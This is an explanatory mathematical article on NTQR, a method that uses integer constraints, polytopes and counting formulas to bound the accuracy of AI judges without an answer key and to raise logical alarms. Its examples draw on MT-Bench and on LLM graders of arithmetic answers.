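# Bounding the accuracy of AI judges without an answer key: integer constraints, polytopes and logical alarms

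## What can be known about judges when there is no answer key

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other language models. A model in this role, called an AI judge, reads one answer or two competing answers and returns a verdict. Measuring a judge's accuracy normally requires an answer key, the list of correct verdicts. Often there isn't one, because human experts may cost too much, take too long, or fail to understand the work they would have to grade. But when several judges give verdicts on the same items, their votes limit how accurate the judges can be. The unknown accuracies can be written as whole-number counts, which linear equations relate to the observed votes. Any combination of accuracies that violates these equations is impossible. Many combinations often remain, but sometimes none of them allows every judge to meet a required standard, in which case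 at least one judge must have fallen short of it.

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, a researcher at Data Engines, worked out most of this method in a series of papers starting in 2023 and in a software package, NTQR. The basic idea requires only two judges and one item.

### Two judges and one disagreement

When two judges give the same item different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, because only one verdict is correct. They therefore cannot both have a perfect record on the test. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls this a no-knowledge alarm because it requires knowing nothing about the test except that the judges disagreed. The reasoning applies to any subject, whether the judges are people or programs.

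Agreement between judges is much less informative than disagreement. According to *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), complete agreement excludes no possible evaluation. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, since judges who agree on every item must have equal scores. But their shared score can be anything from zero to perfect, so without an answer key nobody can show that they have missed an accuracy requirement, however strict.

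Both situations occur in the votes that Corrada-Emmanuel takes from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark for testing language models as judges of chatbot answers. On question 148, the team that built the benchmark preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's answer to GPT-4's, while GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own, so they cannot both be right. On question 82, the team and the judge both preferred GPT-4's answer to Claude-v1's, but a weighted vote of human experts favored Claude-v1. Someone who saw only the two matching votes would have had no reason to suspect that either was wrong.

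Judges disagree often enough for the argument to be useful. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support by language models, compares three judge models that chose among win, loss and tie. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same label on 66% to 76% of the items. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong. For the pair that agreed on 66% of the items, the two error rates therefore add up to at least 34%, so at least one judge was wrong on at least 17% of the items, whatever the right answers were.

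### Graders as classifiers

The argument assumes that a judge chooses its verdict from a fixed list. Language models often produce open-ended text, such as essays, but the model that grades an essay usually does choose from a list. In MT-Bench, the judge sees two answers and picks the first, the second or a tie. It is in effect a classifier, which sorts each item into one of R categories, here with R = 3. This format is still standard. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) defines a judge protocol by the labels A, B and Tie, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs with the same three options.

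Other values of R also work. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses five verdicts, from a clear win through a tie to a clear loss. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, points out that essay marks fit too. Pass or fail gives two labels, and a whole-number mark out of 100 gives about a hundred. The arithmetic ignores the order of the marks, so a judge who gives 79 when the correct mark is 80 is counted as wrong.

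*Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists some typical faults of AI judges, such as favouring their own output and reacting to the order of the answers and to style. It also describes one popular response, a panel of smaller models from different families. The panel, however, needs checking as much as a single judge does. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, compare the difficulty to the principal-agent problem in economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent and has neither the time nor the ability to supervise the work. Adding a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor is also an agent. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either take the judge's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

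Corrada-Emmanuel observes that lengthening the chain has one good effect. The original task may be impossible to formalise, but a judge comparing two attempts at it outputs only a label, and labels are easy to count.

### A test with three items

A *judge* is any AI model or person that gives each item exactly one *label* from a list of R. A test has N judges and Q items. The *answer key* is the unknown list of correct labels, one for each item. A *vote pattern* is the combination of labels that the N judges gave to one item, so $R^N$ patterns are possible.

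Suppose two judges each label three items A or B. Both label the first two items A. On the third, judge 1 chooses A and judge 2 chooses B. The pattern AA therefore occurs twice and the pattern AB once.

An *evaluation* gives, for every vote pattern p and every label ℓ, the number $x_{p,\ell}$ of items that have pattern p and truly carry label ℓ. In the example only two of these numbers are free. The count $x_{AA,A}$ can be 0, 1 or 2, and $x_{AB,A}$ can be 0 or 1. Judge 1 has $x_{AA,A} + x_{AB,A}$ items right and judge 2 has $x_{AA,A} + 1 - x_{AB,A}$, which leaves six evaluations:

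| AA items that are truly A | True label of the AB item | Judge 1: items right | Judge 2: items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 2 |

There are eight conceivable answer keys but only six evaluations, because an evaluation records how many of the AA items are truly A but not which ones. Before anyone sees the votes, a test of this size has 120 evaluations, the number of ways to spread three items over the eight combinations of vote pattern and true label. Those 120 are the *possible set*, and the six in the table are the *consistent set*. Adding "tie" as a third label increases the consistent set to 18, since both judges can then be wrong on the item on which they disagree.

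Counting labels gives two coarser summaries. The *key totals* count the items that truly carry each label (three A and no B in the last row), and the *response totals* count how often each judge used each label (judge 2 used A twice and B once). The NTQR documentation stresses how much the key totals simplify the problem, because they reduce every answer key, on any subject, to a point with R whole-number coordinates, and a test of fixed size has finitely many such points.

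The six evaluations can also be plotted on a graph, with $x_{AA,A}$ on one axis and $x_{AB,A}$ on the other. The constraints $0 \le x_{AA,A} \le 2$ and $0 \le x_{AB,A} \le 1$ define a rectangle. A bounded region defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities is a *polytope*, and the points in it with whole-number coordinates are its *lattice points*. Each lattice point of the rectangle is one evaluation, and the other points are not possible evaluations. At the point (2, ½), for instance, half of the third item would truly be A and each judge would have two and a half items right, or 83%.

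The difference matters when a user sets a standard, such as 80% accuracy from both judges over the whole test. The fractional point meets this *accuracy specification*, but in every row of the table at least one judge gets no more than two items right, or 67%. An *alarm* is a procedure that sounds when no consistent evaluation lets every judge meet the specification, so it should sound here. If the user had required 60%, the last two rows would have met the specification and the alarm would not have sounded.

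### Consistency without correctness

A claim about the judges is *consistent* with the votes if at least one possible answer key would make it true, and *correct* if the actual key does. In the example, the votes are consistent with the claim that judge 2 got everything right (fifth row) and with the claim that judge 2 got everything wrong (second row). Finding out which claim is correct, if either is, requires the actual key. The claim that both judges got everything right is false because no key would make it true.

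So the votes alone can prove that at least one judge failed, but never that all of them did well. A proof of failure also doesn't identify which judge failed, since the last two rows of the table differ only in that the judges are swapped.

Corrada-Emmanuel offers this modest kind of knowledge as a way out of the regress of judges judging judges. A grading method that relies on anything besides the votes, such as an assumed error rate, needs a second method to check the assumption, then a third to check the second, and so on. If a method only does arithmetic on the votes, only the arithmetic needs checking. That is fair as far as it goes, but every item must also have a correct label and the test must measure something worth measuring, and votes cannot establish either condition.

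The condition on labels is hard to meet when judgments depend on taste. Corrada-Emmanuel cites agreement of about 80% among human experts on MT-Bench's three labels. *MindTailor* reports about 81% on the same benchmark without ties and about 63% with them, and the lower figure is the relevant one for a three-label test. If the experts cannot agree, a key built from their votes is open to doubt. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating such a key as one more judge. If the alarm goes off only after the key is added, the key may be wrong.

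### One estimate or every possibility

Most research on grading without a key has had a more ambitious aim, namely one accuracy figure for each judge. The crudest method lets the majority write the key. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, explains the flaw with three judges and two labels. The items with pattern ABA divide into those that are truly A and those that are truly B,

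$$n_{ABA} = x_{ABA,A} + x_{ABA,B},$$

and majority voting sets the last count to zero. The accuracies that come out always look sensible, even when they are far off, so the user gets no warning.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates, one for every combination of true and recorded answer. The EM algorithm searches for the rates that make the records most probable. It estimates the true answers from the current rates, re-estimates the rates from those answers, and repeats. The model assumes conditional independence, which means that among items with the same true answer, one observer's mistake does not change the probability of another's.

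Spectral methods replace this search with linear algebra. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, used it to rank classifiers, and Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, went on to estimate the accuracies themselves. Code two labels as +1 and −1. Under conditional independence, the covariance between the votes of judges i and j is

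$$(1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1),$$

where b is the difference between the shares of the two true labels and $\pi_i$ is judge i's accuracy averaged over the two labels. Anyone can compute the covariances from the votes, and three judges supply enough of these products to recover the factors, up to a sign, once b is known or estimated. The sign is no small matter, because a panel that is nearly always right and a panel that is nearly always wrong produce the same covariances. (The three-item table has the same symmetry: exchange the true labels, and scores of 3 and 2 become 0 and 1.) Jaffe and colleagues settle the sign by assuming that more than half of the classifiers do better than chance.

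Recent work continues this tradition. *BayesJudge* (2026) models each human rater with a table of error rates over A, tie and B, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) infers a reliability for each judge model from pairwise comparisons alone. *AGORA* (2026) settles some modelling choices for pairwise votes by checking predictions on a held-out fifth of the votes. This check needs no answer key, but a model can predict votes well without finding the truth, because judges who share a mistake are easy to predict. Vote entropy, a common measure of how divided a panel is, has a similar weakness. It is zero whether the panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes.

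A point estimate is far more informative than a list of all the scores the votes allow if its assumptions hold, but if they fail, nobody can measure its error without the answer key. The list makes no assumption about how the judges' errors are correlated, and its width shows how much the votes leave undecided. It can also catch a bad estimate. An algorithm that estimated two correct answers for each judge in the three-item test would be provably wrong, since no row of the table has those scores. The list can only check claims about the test at hand. Dawid and Skene's error rates belong to a model that could also describe future records, whereas the counts in an evaluation, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge, give no information about the judges' earlier or later performance.

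### From agreement equations to NTQR

The two approaches part company over an equation from 2014. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, considered classifiers with two labels and noted that two of them agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ are their error rates and $e_{ij}$ is the rate at which they err together, their rate of agreement is

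$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}.$$

Similar equations hold for larger groups. With N classifiers there are $2^N - N - 1$ equations and $2^N - 1$ unknowns, so three classifiers give four equations in seven unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. To pick one, Platanios and colleagues required every classifier to beat chance and chose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the equations allow. The estimated error rates were off by about half a percentage point on average for a collection of noun-phrase classifiers, but by about 11 points for four classifiers on brain-imaging data. A user without labels could not have told which of these two cases applied.

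*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) came closer still to the disagreement argument. If one classifier labels a noun phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. But the paper combined this with the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree, and used both to calculate, probabilistically, what was again a single error rate for each classifier.

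Corrada-Emmanuel keeps the whole family of solutions. This requires a count for every pattern of labels, and agreement rates are too coarse because they cover only the R patterns, out of $R^N$, in which every judge gives the same label. An earlier algebraic solution, covered by a 2010 US patent, applies to judges whose errors are independent. The streaming paper of June 2023 still took a similar approach and produced two candidate answers. In December 2023 Corrada-Emmanuel set out to describe every evaluation that fits the votes, without assuming independence. The name NTQR dates from this stage and stands for N experts taking T tests of Q questions with R possible responses.

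The first alarm followed in 2024, for two-label classifiers required to exceed 50% accuracy on each label. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues credit Parker and Bharadwaj with recognizing that the older algebra could serve as a logic for verifying evaluations. The two 2025 papers extended the alarm to three labels and to language-model judges, with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench as the worked example. By late 2026 the NTQR package had reached version 0.9 on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Its description there, *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, restricts it for now to research and teaching and presents it as a complement to other safety tools.

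## Turning votes into integer constraints

An evaluation has one count $x_{p,\ell}$ for each combination of the $R^N$ vote patterns and the $R$ true labels, which gives $R^{N+1}$ unknowns. With three judges and three labels, there are 81 unknowns. Each count is a non-negative integer. Two sets of sums over these counts express everything else that the votes imply.

### A table with known totals

The counts fit in a table with one row for each vote pattern and one column for each true label. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues could fill in one such table because they had an answer key. They asked three language models, Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, to check 281 answers that a fourth, PaLM 2, had given to arithmetic problems. Label A means the answer is incorrect, and label B means it is correct. Each pattern lists the judges' votes in the order named above.

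| Vote pattern | Truly A | Truly B | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| AAB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ABA | 113 | 8 | 121 |
| BAA | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| BBA | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| BAB | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ABB | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| BBB | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| Key total | 237 | 44 | 281 |

Without the key, a user would see only the last column. Each row must still add up to its observed total, and each column must add up to its key total:

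$$\sum_{\ell} x_{p,\ell} = n_p \ \text{ for every pattern } p, \qquad \sum_{p} x_{p,\ell} = q_\ell \ \text{ for every label } \ell.$$

*The Algebra and Geometry of the Axioms of Unsupervised Evaluation*, a page of the NTQR software's documentation, calls the row equations "observable axioms" and the column equations "simplex axioms". A simplex here is the set of non-negative points whose coordinates have a fixed sum. Both sets of equations are linear and the unknowns are integers, so together they form a linear Diophantine system.

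The row equations alone don't determine how many records in each row were truly A. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024), three neural networks sorted 20,000 American census records by employment status. The pattern ABA occurred 649 times. According to the answer key, 283 of those records were truly A and 366 were truly B. Majority voting would make all 649 A, and an algebraic estimate that assumes independent errors gives 253 A and 396 B. Each split adds up to 649, and the splits in the other seven rows also add up to their observed counts, so all three sets of splits are consistent with the votes. Yet the total number of A records is 2,000 in the answer key, 3,583 under majority voting and 1,776 under the algebraic estimate.

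Since the key totals are unknown, the usual procedure is to assume one set of them, work out what follows, and repeat the work for every other set. Under each assumption the problem becomes a table with known row sums and known column sums. To see how much freedom remains, leave out the last row and the last column and fill in the rest. Subtraction then supplies every missing entry. The number of free entries, which is the dimension of the set of solutions, is therefore

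$$(R^N-1)(R-1).$$

For the three graders of PaLM 2 this gives 7 × 1 = 7. NTQR's documentation reaches the same figure in two steps. The column equations reduce the $R^{N+1}$ unknowns to $R(R^N-1)$ free ones, here 14, and the row equations remove another $R^N-1$. (One row equation is redundant, because the rows and the columns both add up to Q.)

The formula gives the largest dimension the table can have. A pattern that never occurred has a row of zeros, which adds nothing to the dimension, so the empty row AAB reduces it from 7 to 6. Empty rows matter much more on tests with many labels. In a simulated test in the NTQR documentation, four judges labelled 100 items with five labels, and only 67 of the 625 possible patterns occurred. If every label appears in the key, the dimension drops from 2,496 to 264.

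Known totals also restrict single entries. No entry can exceed its row total or its column total, and each must be at least its row total minus the totals of the other columns. With 44 truly B items in the arithmetic test, at least 77 of the 121 ABA items must be truly A. Keeping every entry within its limits is not enough, as NTQR's programming notes point out, because the entries in a row must also add up to the observed count.

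The equations always have a solution if the pattern counts are non-negative integers that add up to Q. If every item had the same true label, each row total would go into that label's column, so the simulated test has exactly one evaluation of this kind for each label. If one of the 100 items had a different label, that item could come from any of the 67 occupied rows, and the software lists 67 evaluations. Forged counts that meet these conditions therefore can't be detected by finding that the equations have no solution, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggested they might be. The equations can only be used to detect summaries that contradict each other, such as pair counts that do not add up to the reported response totals. For the same reason, the votes can't conflict with the equations until the user adds a requirement on accuracy.

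### One judge, two labels, ten items

Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the effect of the constraints with a single judge who answers A four times and B six times on a ten-item test. With one judge, a vote pattern is that judge's label, so the table has two rows and two columns. The entry $x_{A,B}$ counts the items the judge called A that were truly B.

Before the judge answers, any four non-negative integers that sum to 10 form a possible evaluation. There are

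$$\frac{11 \times 12 \times 13}{6} = 286$$

of them. Three numbers are enough to specify each one, namely the two correct counts $x_{A,A}$ and $x_{B,B}$ and the key total $q_A$. Plotted on three axes, the 286 points fill a tetrahedron.

Once the response totals are known, the judge cannot have more than four correct A answers or more than six correct B answers. These ceilings reduce 286 evaluations to 210. They trim the tetrahedron but leave it solid. (The paper also prints 285 and 235 for these two figures in an earlier passage. Direct counting gives 286 and 210, which the paper has a page later.)

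Far more evaluations disappear when the rows and the columns have to agree. Consider three correct A answers, one correct B answer and seven truly A items. Both correct counts respect their ceilings, yet nobody can complete the table:

| | Truly A | Truly B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answered A | 3 | ? | 4 |
| Judge answered B | ? | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The judge answered B six times and was right once, so five of those items were truly A. Adding the three correct A answers makes eight truly A items, but the key has only seven. Two correct A answers instead of three would bring the total to seven.

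The general condition comes from subtracting one equation from another. The first column requires $q_A = x_{A,A} + x_{B,A}$ and the second row requires $6 = x_{B,A} + x_{B,B}$. The unknown errors $x_{B,A}$ cancel, which leaves

$$x_{A,A} - q_A + 6 - x_{B,B} = 0.$$

The impossible evaluation gives 3 − 7 + 6 − 1 = 1, so it is off by the one surplus item. Only 35 of the 210 evaluations satisfy the equation, and they all lie on a plane that cuts through the tetrahedron. Counting by rows also gives 35. From 0 to 4 of the four A answers can be correct, and from 0 to 6 of the six B answers. These two numbers are independent, so there are (4 + 1)(6 + 1) = 35 combinations, and each combination determines the key total.

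About 12% of the original evaluations remain. For one judge with R labels, the equations remove R − 1 dimensions, so Corrada-Emmanuel expects the remaining share to shrink roughly as $1/Q^{R-1}$, which is a tenth in this example. By the same count, a test of 1,000 items has 167,668,501 possible evaluations, and only 501 × 501 = 251,001 remain if the judge used each label 500 times.

### What the papers call axioms

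The equation that cut 210 evaluations to 35 is the two-label case of what Corrada-Emmanuel calls the one-judge axiom. The papers write R where this section has x and n, and Q where it has q. For any number of labels the axiom reads

$$x_{\ell,\ell} - q_\ell + \sum_{r\neq\ell} n_r - \sum_{r\neq\ell}\sum_{k\neq\ell} x_{r,k} = 0,$$

where $n_r$ is the number of times the judge used label r.

The axiom states that two groups add up to the $\sum_{r\neq\ell} n_r$ items to which the judge gave a label other than ℓ. The first group is the items that truly are ℓ, which are the judge's $q_\ell - x_{\ell,\ell}$ misses. The second is the items that truly have some other label, which the double sum counts. Corrada-Emmanuel proves the axiom by expanding each total into table entries until every term cancels.

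So the axiom is a combination of row and column equations. Conversely, if the column equations hold, the double sum equals everything outside column ℓ minus the items that the judge wrongly called ℓ, and the axiom reduces to $n_\ell = \sum_k x_{\ell,k}$, which is row ℓ of the table. There is one axiom for each label, but the R axioms add up to zero, so only R − 1 are independent. With two labels, the A and B versions are the same equation.

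For two judges, the axiom follows from counting errors on the items that share a true label. Let $c_{i,\ell}$ be the number of truly ℓ items that judge i labelled correctly, and let there be two labels. Among the $q_B$ truly B items, the number on which both judges are right is

$$x_{BB,B} = q_B - (\text{judge 1's errors}) - (\text{judge 2's errors}) + (\text{joint errors}).$$

The last term is necessary because the two subtractions remove each joint error twice. Judge i answered A wrongly on $n_{i,A} - c_{i,A}$ items, since every A answer that was not correct fell on a truly B item. The judges answered A together, and wrongly, on $n_{AA} - x_{AA,A}$ items. Substituting these expressions gives

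$$x_{AA,A} + x_{BB,B} = q_B - (n_{1,A}+n_{2,A}) + n_{AA} + (c_{1,A}+c_{2,A}).$$

The arithmetic graders' results can be used to check the equation. Claude answered A 146 times and was right 136 of those times. Mistral answered A 27 times and was right 26 of those times. Both answered A on 12 items. The right-hand side is therefore 44 − 173 + 12 + 162 = 45. This matches the table, where both models were right on 12 truly A items and 33 truly B items. The main text of the 2024 paper has $q_A$ where $q_B$ belongs, which replaces 44 with 237, so the two sides no longer match. The appendix has the correct version.

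With more than two labels, two judges can both be wrong by giving either the same wrong label or different wrong labels. The general two-judge axiom has a separate term for each case. Its derivation otherwise follows the same steps, using row equations to replace error counts with observed counts where possible.

These relations are called axioms, presumably because they hold on every test, whatever its subject, but the name is a little grand for identities that anyone can derive from the sums of a table. Since version 0.7.6, the software's documentation has recommended the row and column equations instead. Corrada-Emmanuel, in *ntqr.raxioms*, describes the older expressions as correct but harder to solve than necessary, because they mix the unknowns for a group of judges with those for its members.

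### From response totals to full patterns

A user can add the vote data in stages, starting with each judge's response totals. Next come pair counts, which record how often two judges gave each combination of labels. With more judges, there are counts for trios and larger groups, up to the full vote patterns. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this sequence a ladder. Each summary can be calculated from the next, more detailed one by addition. For example, the number of times judge 1 answered A is the number of AA items plus the number of AB items. Any evaluation that fits the more detailed summary must therefore also fit the coarser one, so each step either rules out evaluations or leaves the set unchanged.

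When we know only each judge's response totals, the key totals are the only link between the judges. All the judges took the same test, so an evaluation of one judge that assumes six items are truly A and an evaluation of another that assumes seven cannot both be correct. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore insists that every comparison between judges use a single set of key totals.

Suppose a second judge takes the ten-item test and answers A seven times and B three times, and that six items are truly A and four are truly B. The first judge gave four A answers, and from 0 to 4 of them may be right. The second judge must have at least 3 of its seven A answers right, because only four items are truly B, and can have at most 6 right. On a graph with each judge's number of correct A answers on its own axis, these limits enclose a rectangle of 5 × 4 = 20 points. The paper plots this rectangle and a matching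 one for label B.

Pair counts remove some of the 20. The two judges must both have answered A on at least one item, since four A answers and seven A answers cannot avoid each other on ten items. Say that they did so exactly once. Then the other patterns must be three AB and six BA, with no BB. The two-judge equation becomes

$$x_{AA,A} + x_{BB,B} = c_{1,A} + c_{2,A} - 6.$$

The left side counts the items both judges got right. They agreed only once, so it can only be 0 or 1, and the two judges' correct A answers must add up to 6 or 7. Eight of the 20 points meet this condition, and they form a diagonal band across the rectangle.

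Even the closest agreement these response totals permit would rule out some points. If the second judge also answered A on all four items the first judge called A, it has at least as many correct A answers as the first judge, and at most three more, because it gave only three other A answers. These limits leave 13 points.

In an example from Corrada-Emmanuel's work on alarms, two judges each choose "model A" ten times and "tie" ten times on a test of 20 items, but they never agree on an item. Based on the response totals alone, both could be perfect, but the pair counts rule that out. Because the judges disagree on every item, they have at most 20 correct verdicts between them, so at least one of them is right on no more than half the items.

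With three or more judges, pair counts are still an incomplete summary. Compare two tests of four items each, on which three judges produce these patterns:

| Test | Vote patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | AAA, ABB, BAB, BBA |
| 2 | AAB, ABA, BAA, BBB |

In both tests, every pair of judges produces AA, AB, BA and BB exactly once, so the tests differ only in their full three-judge patterns. If exactly one item is truly A, it could be the item with pattern AAA in test 1, and each judge would then have three of the four items right. In test 2, whichever item is truly A, at least one judge has only one item right.

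In addition to the row and column equations, the NTQR documentation lists a third set, the marginalization equations. These require the counts for a group of judges to add up to the counts for each smaller group within it. Software needs them if it treats the counts for pairs and single judges as separate unknowns. If the unknowns are the full table entries, the smaller counts are sums of those entries, and the equations hold automatically.

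### From an evaluation to correct counts

A full table contains much more than most users want to know. To obtain the number of truly ℓ items that judge i labelled correctly, add the entries in column ℓ for every pattern in which judge i gave that label:

$$c_{i,\ell} = \sum_{p\,:\,p_i=\ell} x_{p,\ell}.$$

Mathematicians call such a step a projection, because it maps a point with many coordinates to a point with fewer. For the three arithmetic graders it turns 16 table entries into six correct counts:

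| Judge | Right on the 237 truly A items | Right on the 44 truly B items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 136 (57%) | 34 (77%) |
| Mistral Large | 26 (11%) | 43 (98%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 211 (89%) | 21 (48%) |

Mistral accepted nearly everything as correct, which made it almost flawless on the answers that were correct and nearly useless on the rest.

Different evaluations often have the same correct counts. The smallest example is a test of four items on which two judges produce the patterns AA, AB, BA and BB once each. In one evaluation, the AA and BB items are truly A and the other two are truly B. In another, the true labels are reversed. Both evaluations give each judge one correct answer out of two on each label. In the first, the judges are wrong on the same truly A item but on different truly B items. In the second, they are wrong on the same truly B item but on different truly A items.

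The projection discards this information about shared errors, but it is still present in the full table. Corrada-Emmanuel measures the error correlation of two judges on truly A items by

$$\frac{x_{AA,A}}{q_A} - \frac{c_{1,A}}{q_A}\cdot\frac{c_{2,A}}{q_A},$$

the share of those items on which both are right, minus the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. In the four-item example it is +¼ for the first evaluation and −¼ for the second.

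With three or more labels, the projection also discards which wrong answer a judge gave. If a judge misses an item whose true label is A, the correct counts don't show whether it answered B or "tie". NTQR's *The Possible and Consistent Evaluation Sets* calls the projected points for each label the "correct cuboid" and warns that the software may return the same point many times because many evaluations lead to it. The name is accurate for two labels and response totals alone, where the limits on the judges form a rectangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. With pair counts or full patterns, the set may be a diagonal band like the one above, which doesn't fill the cuboid around it. An alarm needs only the projected points, because an accuracy specification concerns each judge's correct answers and ignores how the errors overlap.

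### Why counts and not accuracies

People usually quote accuracies, so it may seem odd to work with counts. The reason is that division spoils the equations. Write $\pi$ for the share of items that are truly A, $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ for a judge's accuracy on each label, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ for the shares of A and B answers that the judge gave. The one-judge equation then becomes

$$\pi(\alpha_A - f_A) = (1-\pi)(\alpha_B - f_B).$$

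The unknown $\pi$ now multiplies the unknown accuracies, so a plane in the space of counts becomes a curved surface in the space of ratios. The equations for pairs and larger groups become polynomials of degree two or higher, and standard methods for linear equations no longer apply.

Ratios also lack the regular spacing of integers. If seven items are truly A, the accuracy on A must be a multiple of one seventh, and if six are, a multiple of one sixth, so the permitted values depend on the key totals. If no item is truly A, the accuracy on A is undefined, while the number of correct answers on A items is zero.

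Nothing prevents the user from stating a requirement as a percentage. "Judge i must reach accuracy τ on label ℓ" means

$$c_{i,\ell} \ge \tau\, q_\ell,$$

which is linear in the counts, even when the key total is unknown, because the user has chosen τ in advance. The version for the whole test, $\sum_\ell c_{i,\ell} \ge \tau Q$, is linear too.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses ratios to prove that the axioms are complete and to study error correlations. Some assumptions about judges are not linear in counts. If two judges' errors on truly A items are exactly uncorrelated, then $x_{AA,A}\,q_A = c_{1,A}\,c_{2,A}$, which is quadratic in the counts. According to the NTQR documentation, the equations for three independent judges are cubic.

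## Counting, listing and sampling the consistent evaluations

The row and column equations leave a finite number of evaluations. Depending on how many remain, a computer can list them all, has to sample them, or can only count them. Counting is by far the easiest, because there are short formulas for the sizes of both the possible set and the consistent set.

### Two product formulas

When n items have the same vote pattern, an evaluation records only how many of them truly carry each of the R labels. The possible evaluations of these items are therefore the ways to split n identical objects into R groups, one for each label. Each split corresponds to one arrangement of n items and R − 1 dividers in a line, so there are $\binom{n+R-1}{R-1}$ splits. For example, two items and three labels give $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ splits.

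As long as the key totals are free, the split of one pattern doesn't affect the split of any other. The consistent set therefore has

$$\prod_p \binom{n_p+R-1}{R-1}$$

members. A pattern that never occurred contributes a factor of 1. For the judge who answered A four times and B six times, the formula gives 5 × 7 = 35, as before.

The possible set works the same way with the columns of the table in place of the rows. Before anyone sees the votes, the $q_\ell$ items with true label ℓ can fall into any of the $R^N$ vote patterns, so at fixed key totals there are

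$$\prod_\ell \binom{q_\ell+R^N-1}{R^N-1}$$

possible evaluations. If the key totals are free too, all Q items spread over the $R^{N+1}$ cells of the table, and the count is $\binom{Q+R^{N+1}-1}{R^{N+1}-1}$. This is where the earlier figures of 286 and 120 come from.

The documentation of NTQR includes a simulated test with three judges, three labels and 20 items. If six items are truly A, eight truly B and six truly C, there are

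$$\binom{32}{6}\binom{34}{8}\binom{32}{6} = 14{,}909{,}583{,}151{,}850{,}720{,}256$$

possible evaluations, or about 1.49 × 10¹⁹. The simulated votes fell into only 12 of the 27 patterns, with counts 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 and seven 1s. The consistent set, over all key totals, has 15 × 10 × 6³ × 3⁷ = 70,858,800 members.

For the simulated test with four judges, five labels and 100 items, NTQR computes 2.05 × 10¹⁸⁸ possible evaluations when each label is correct for 20 items, and 7.73 × 10¹²⁴ when one label is correct for all 100. The set of consistent evaluations is smallest if one of the 67 observed patterns has 34 items and the others have one each, and largest if the items are spread as evenly as possible. These two extremes give the range in the last row below. The second row uses the votes of the two judges that Corrada-Emmanuel compares on MT-Bench, where six patterns occurred 3, 2, 10, 1, 6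 and 3 times.

| Judges, labels, items | Key totals | Possible evaluations | Consistent evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | 11 | 286 | 35 |
| 2, 3, 25 (MT-Bench) | 351 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3,326,400 |
| 3, 3, 20 (simulated) | 231 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 70,858,800 |
| 4, 5, 100 (simulated) | 4,598,126 | about 10¹⁹² | 10⁵¹ to 4 × 10⁶² |

A small consistent set can still include a wide range of scores. If three judges all answer A on all 20 items, only $\binom{22}{2} = 231$ evaluations remain, the fewest that any votes can leave, yet these include every shared score from 0 to 20. If each of the 20 items has a different pattern, 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) evaluations remain, but none gives all three judges a perfect score. More varied votes leave more evaluations, even though disagreements between the judges rule out some combinations of scores.

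### One count for each key total

The product formula for the consistent set adds up all the key totals. To separate them, replace each factor by a polynomial. With two labels, a pattern that occurred n times becomes

$$1 + y + y^2 + \dots + y^n,$$

where the exponent of y is the number of those items that are truly A. When polynomials are multiplied, exponents add, just as the truly A items add across patterns. The coefficient of $y^q$ in the product is therefore the number of consistent evaluations with q truly A items.

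For pattern counts 2, 1 and 2, the product is

$$(1+y+y^2)(1+y)(1+y+y^2) = 1+3y+5y^2+5y^3+3y^4+y^5.$$

There is one evaluation with no items that are truly A, three with one, five with two, and so on. The coefficients add up to 18, which is also 3 × 2 × 3.

A third label requires a second variable. A pattern that occurred n times is then represented by the sum of all terms $y^i z^j$ with i + j at most n, where i counts the truly A items, j counts the truly B items, and the rest are truly C. For NTQR's 20-item test, the coefficient of $y^6z^8$ is 1,866,675, which is the number of evaluations consistent with the votes at the key totals (6, 8, 6). This is about one in eight trillion of the possible evaluations at those totals.

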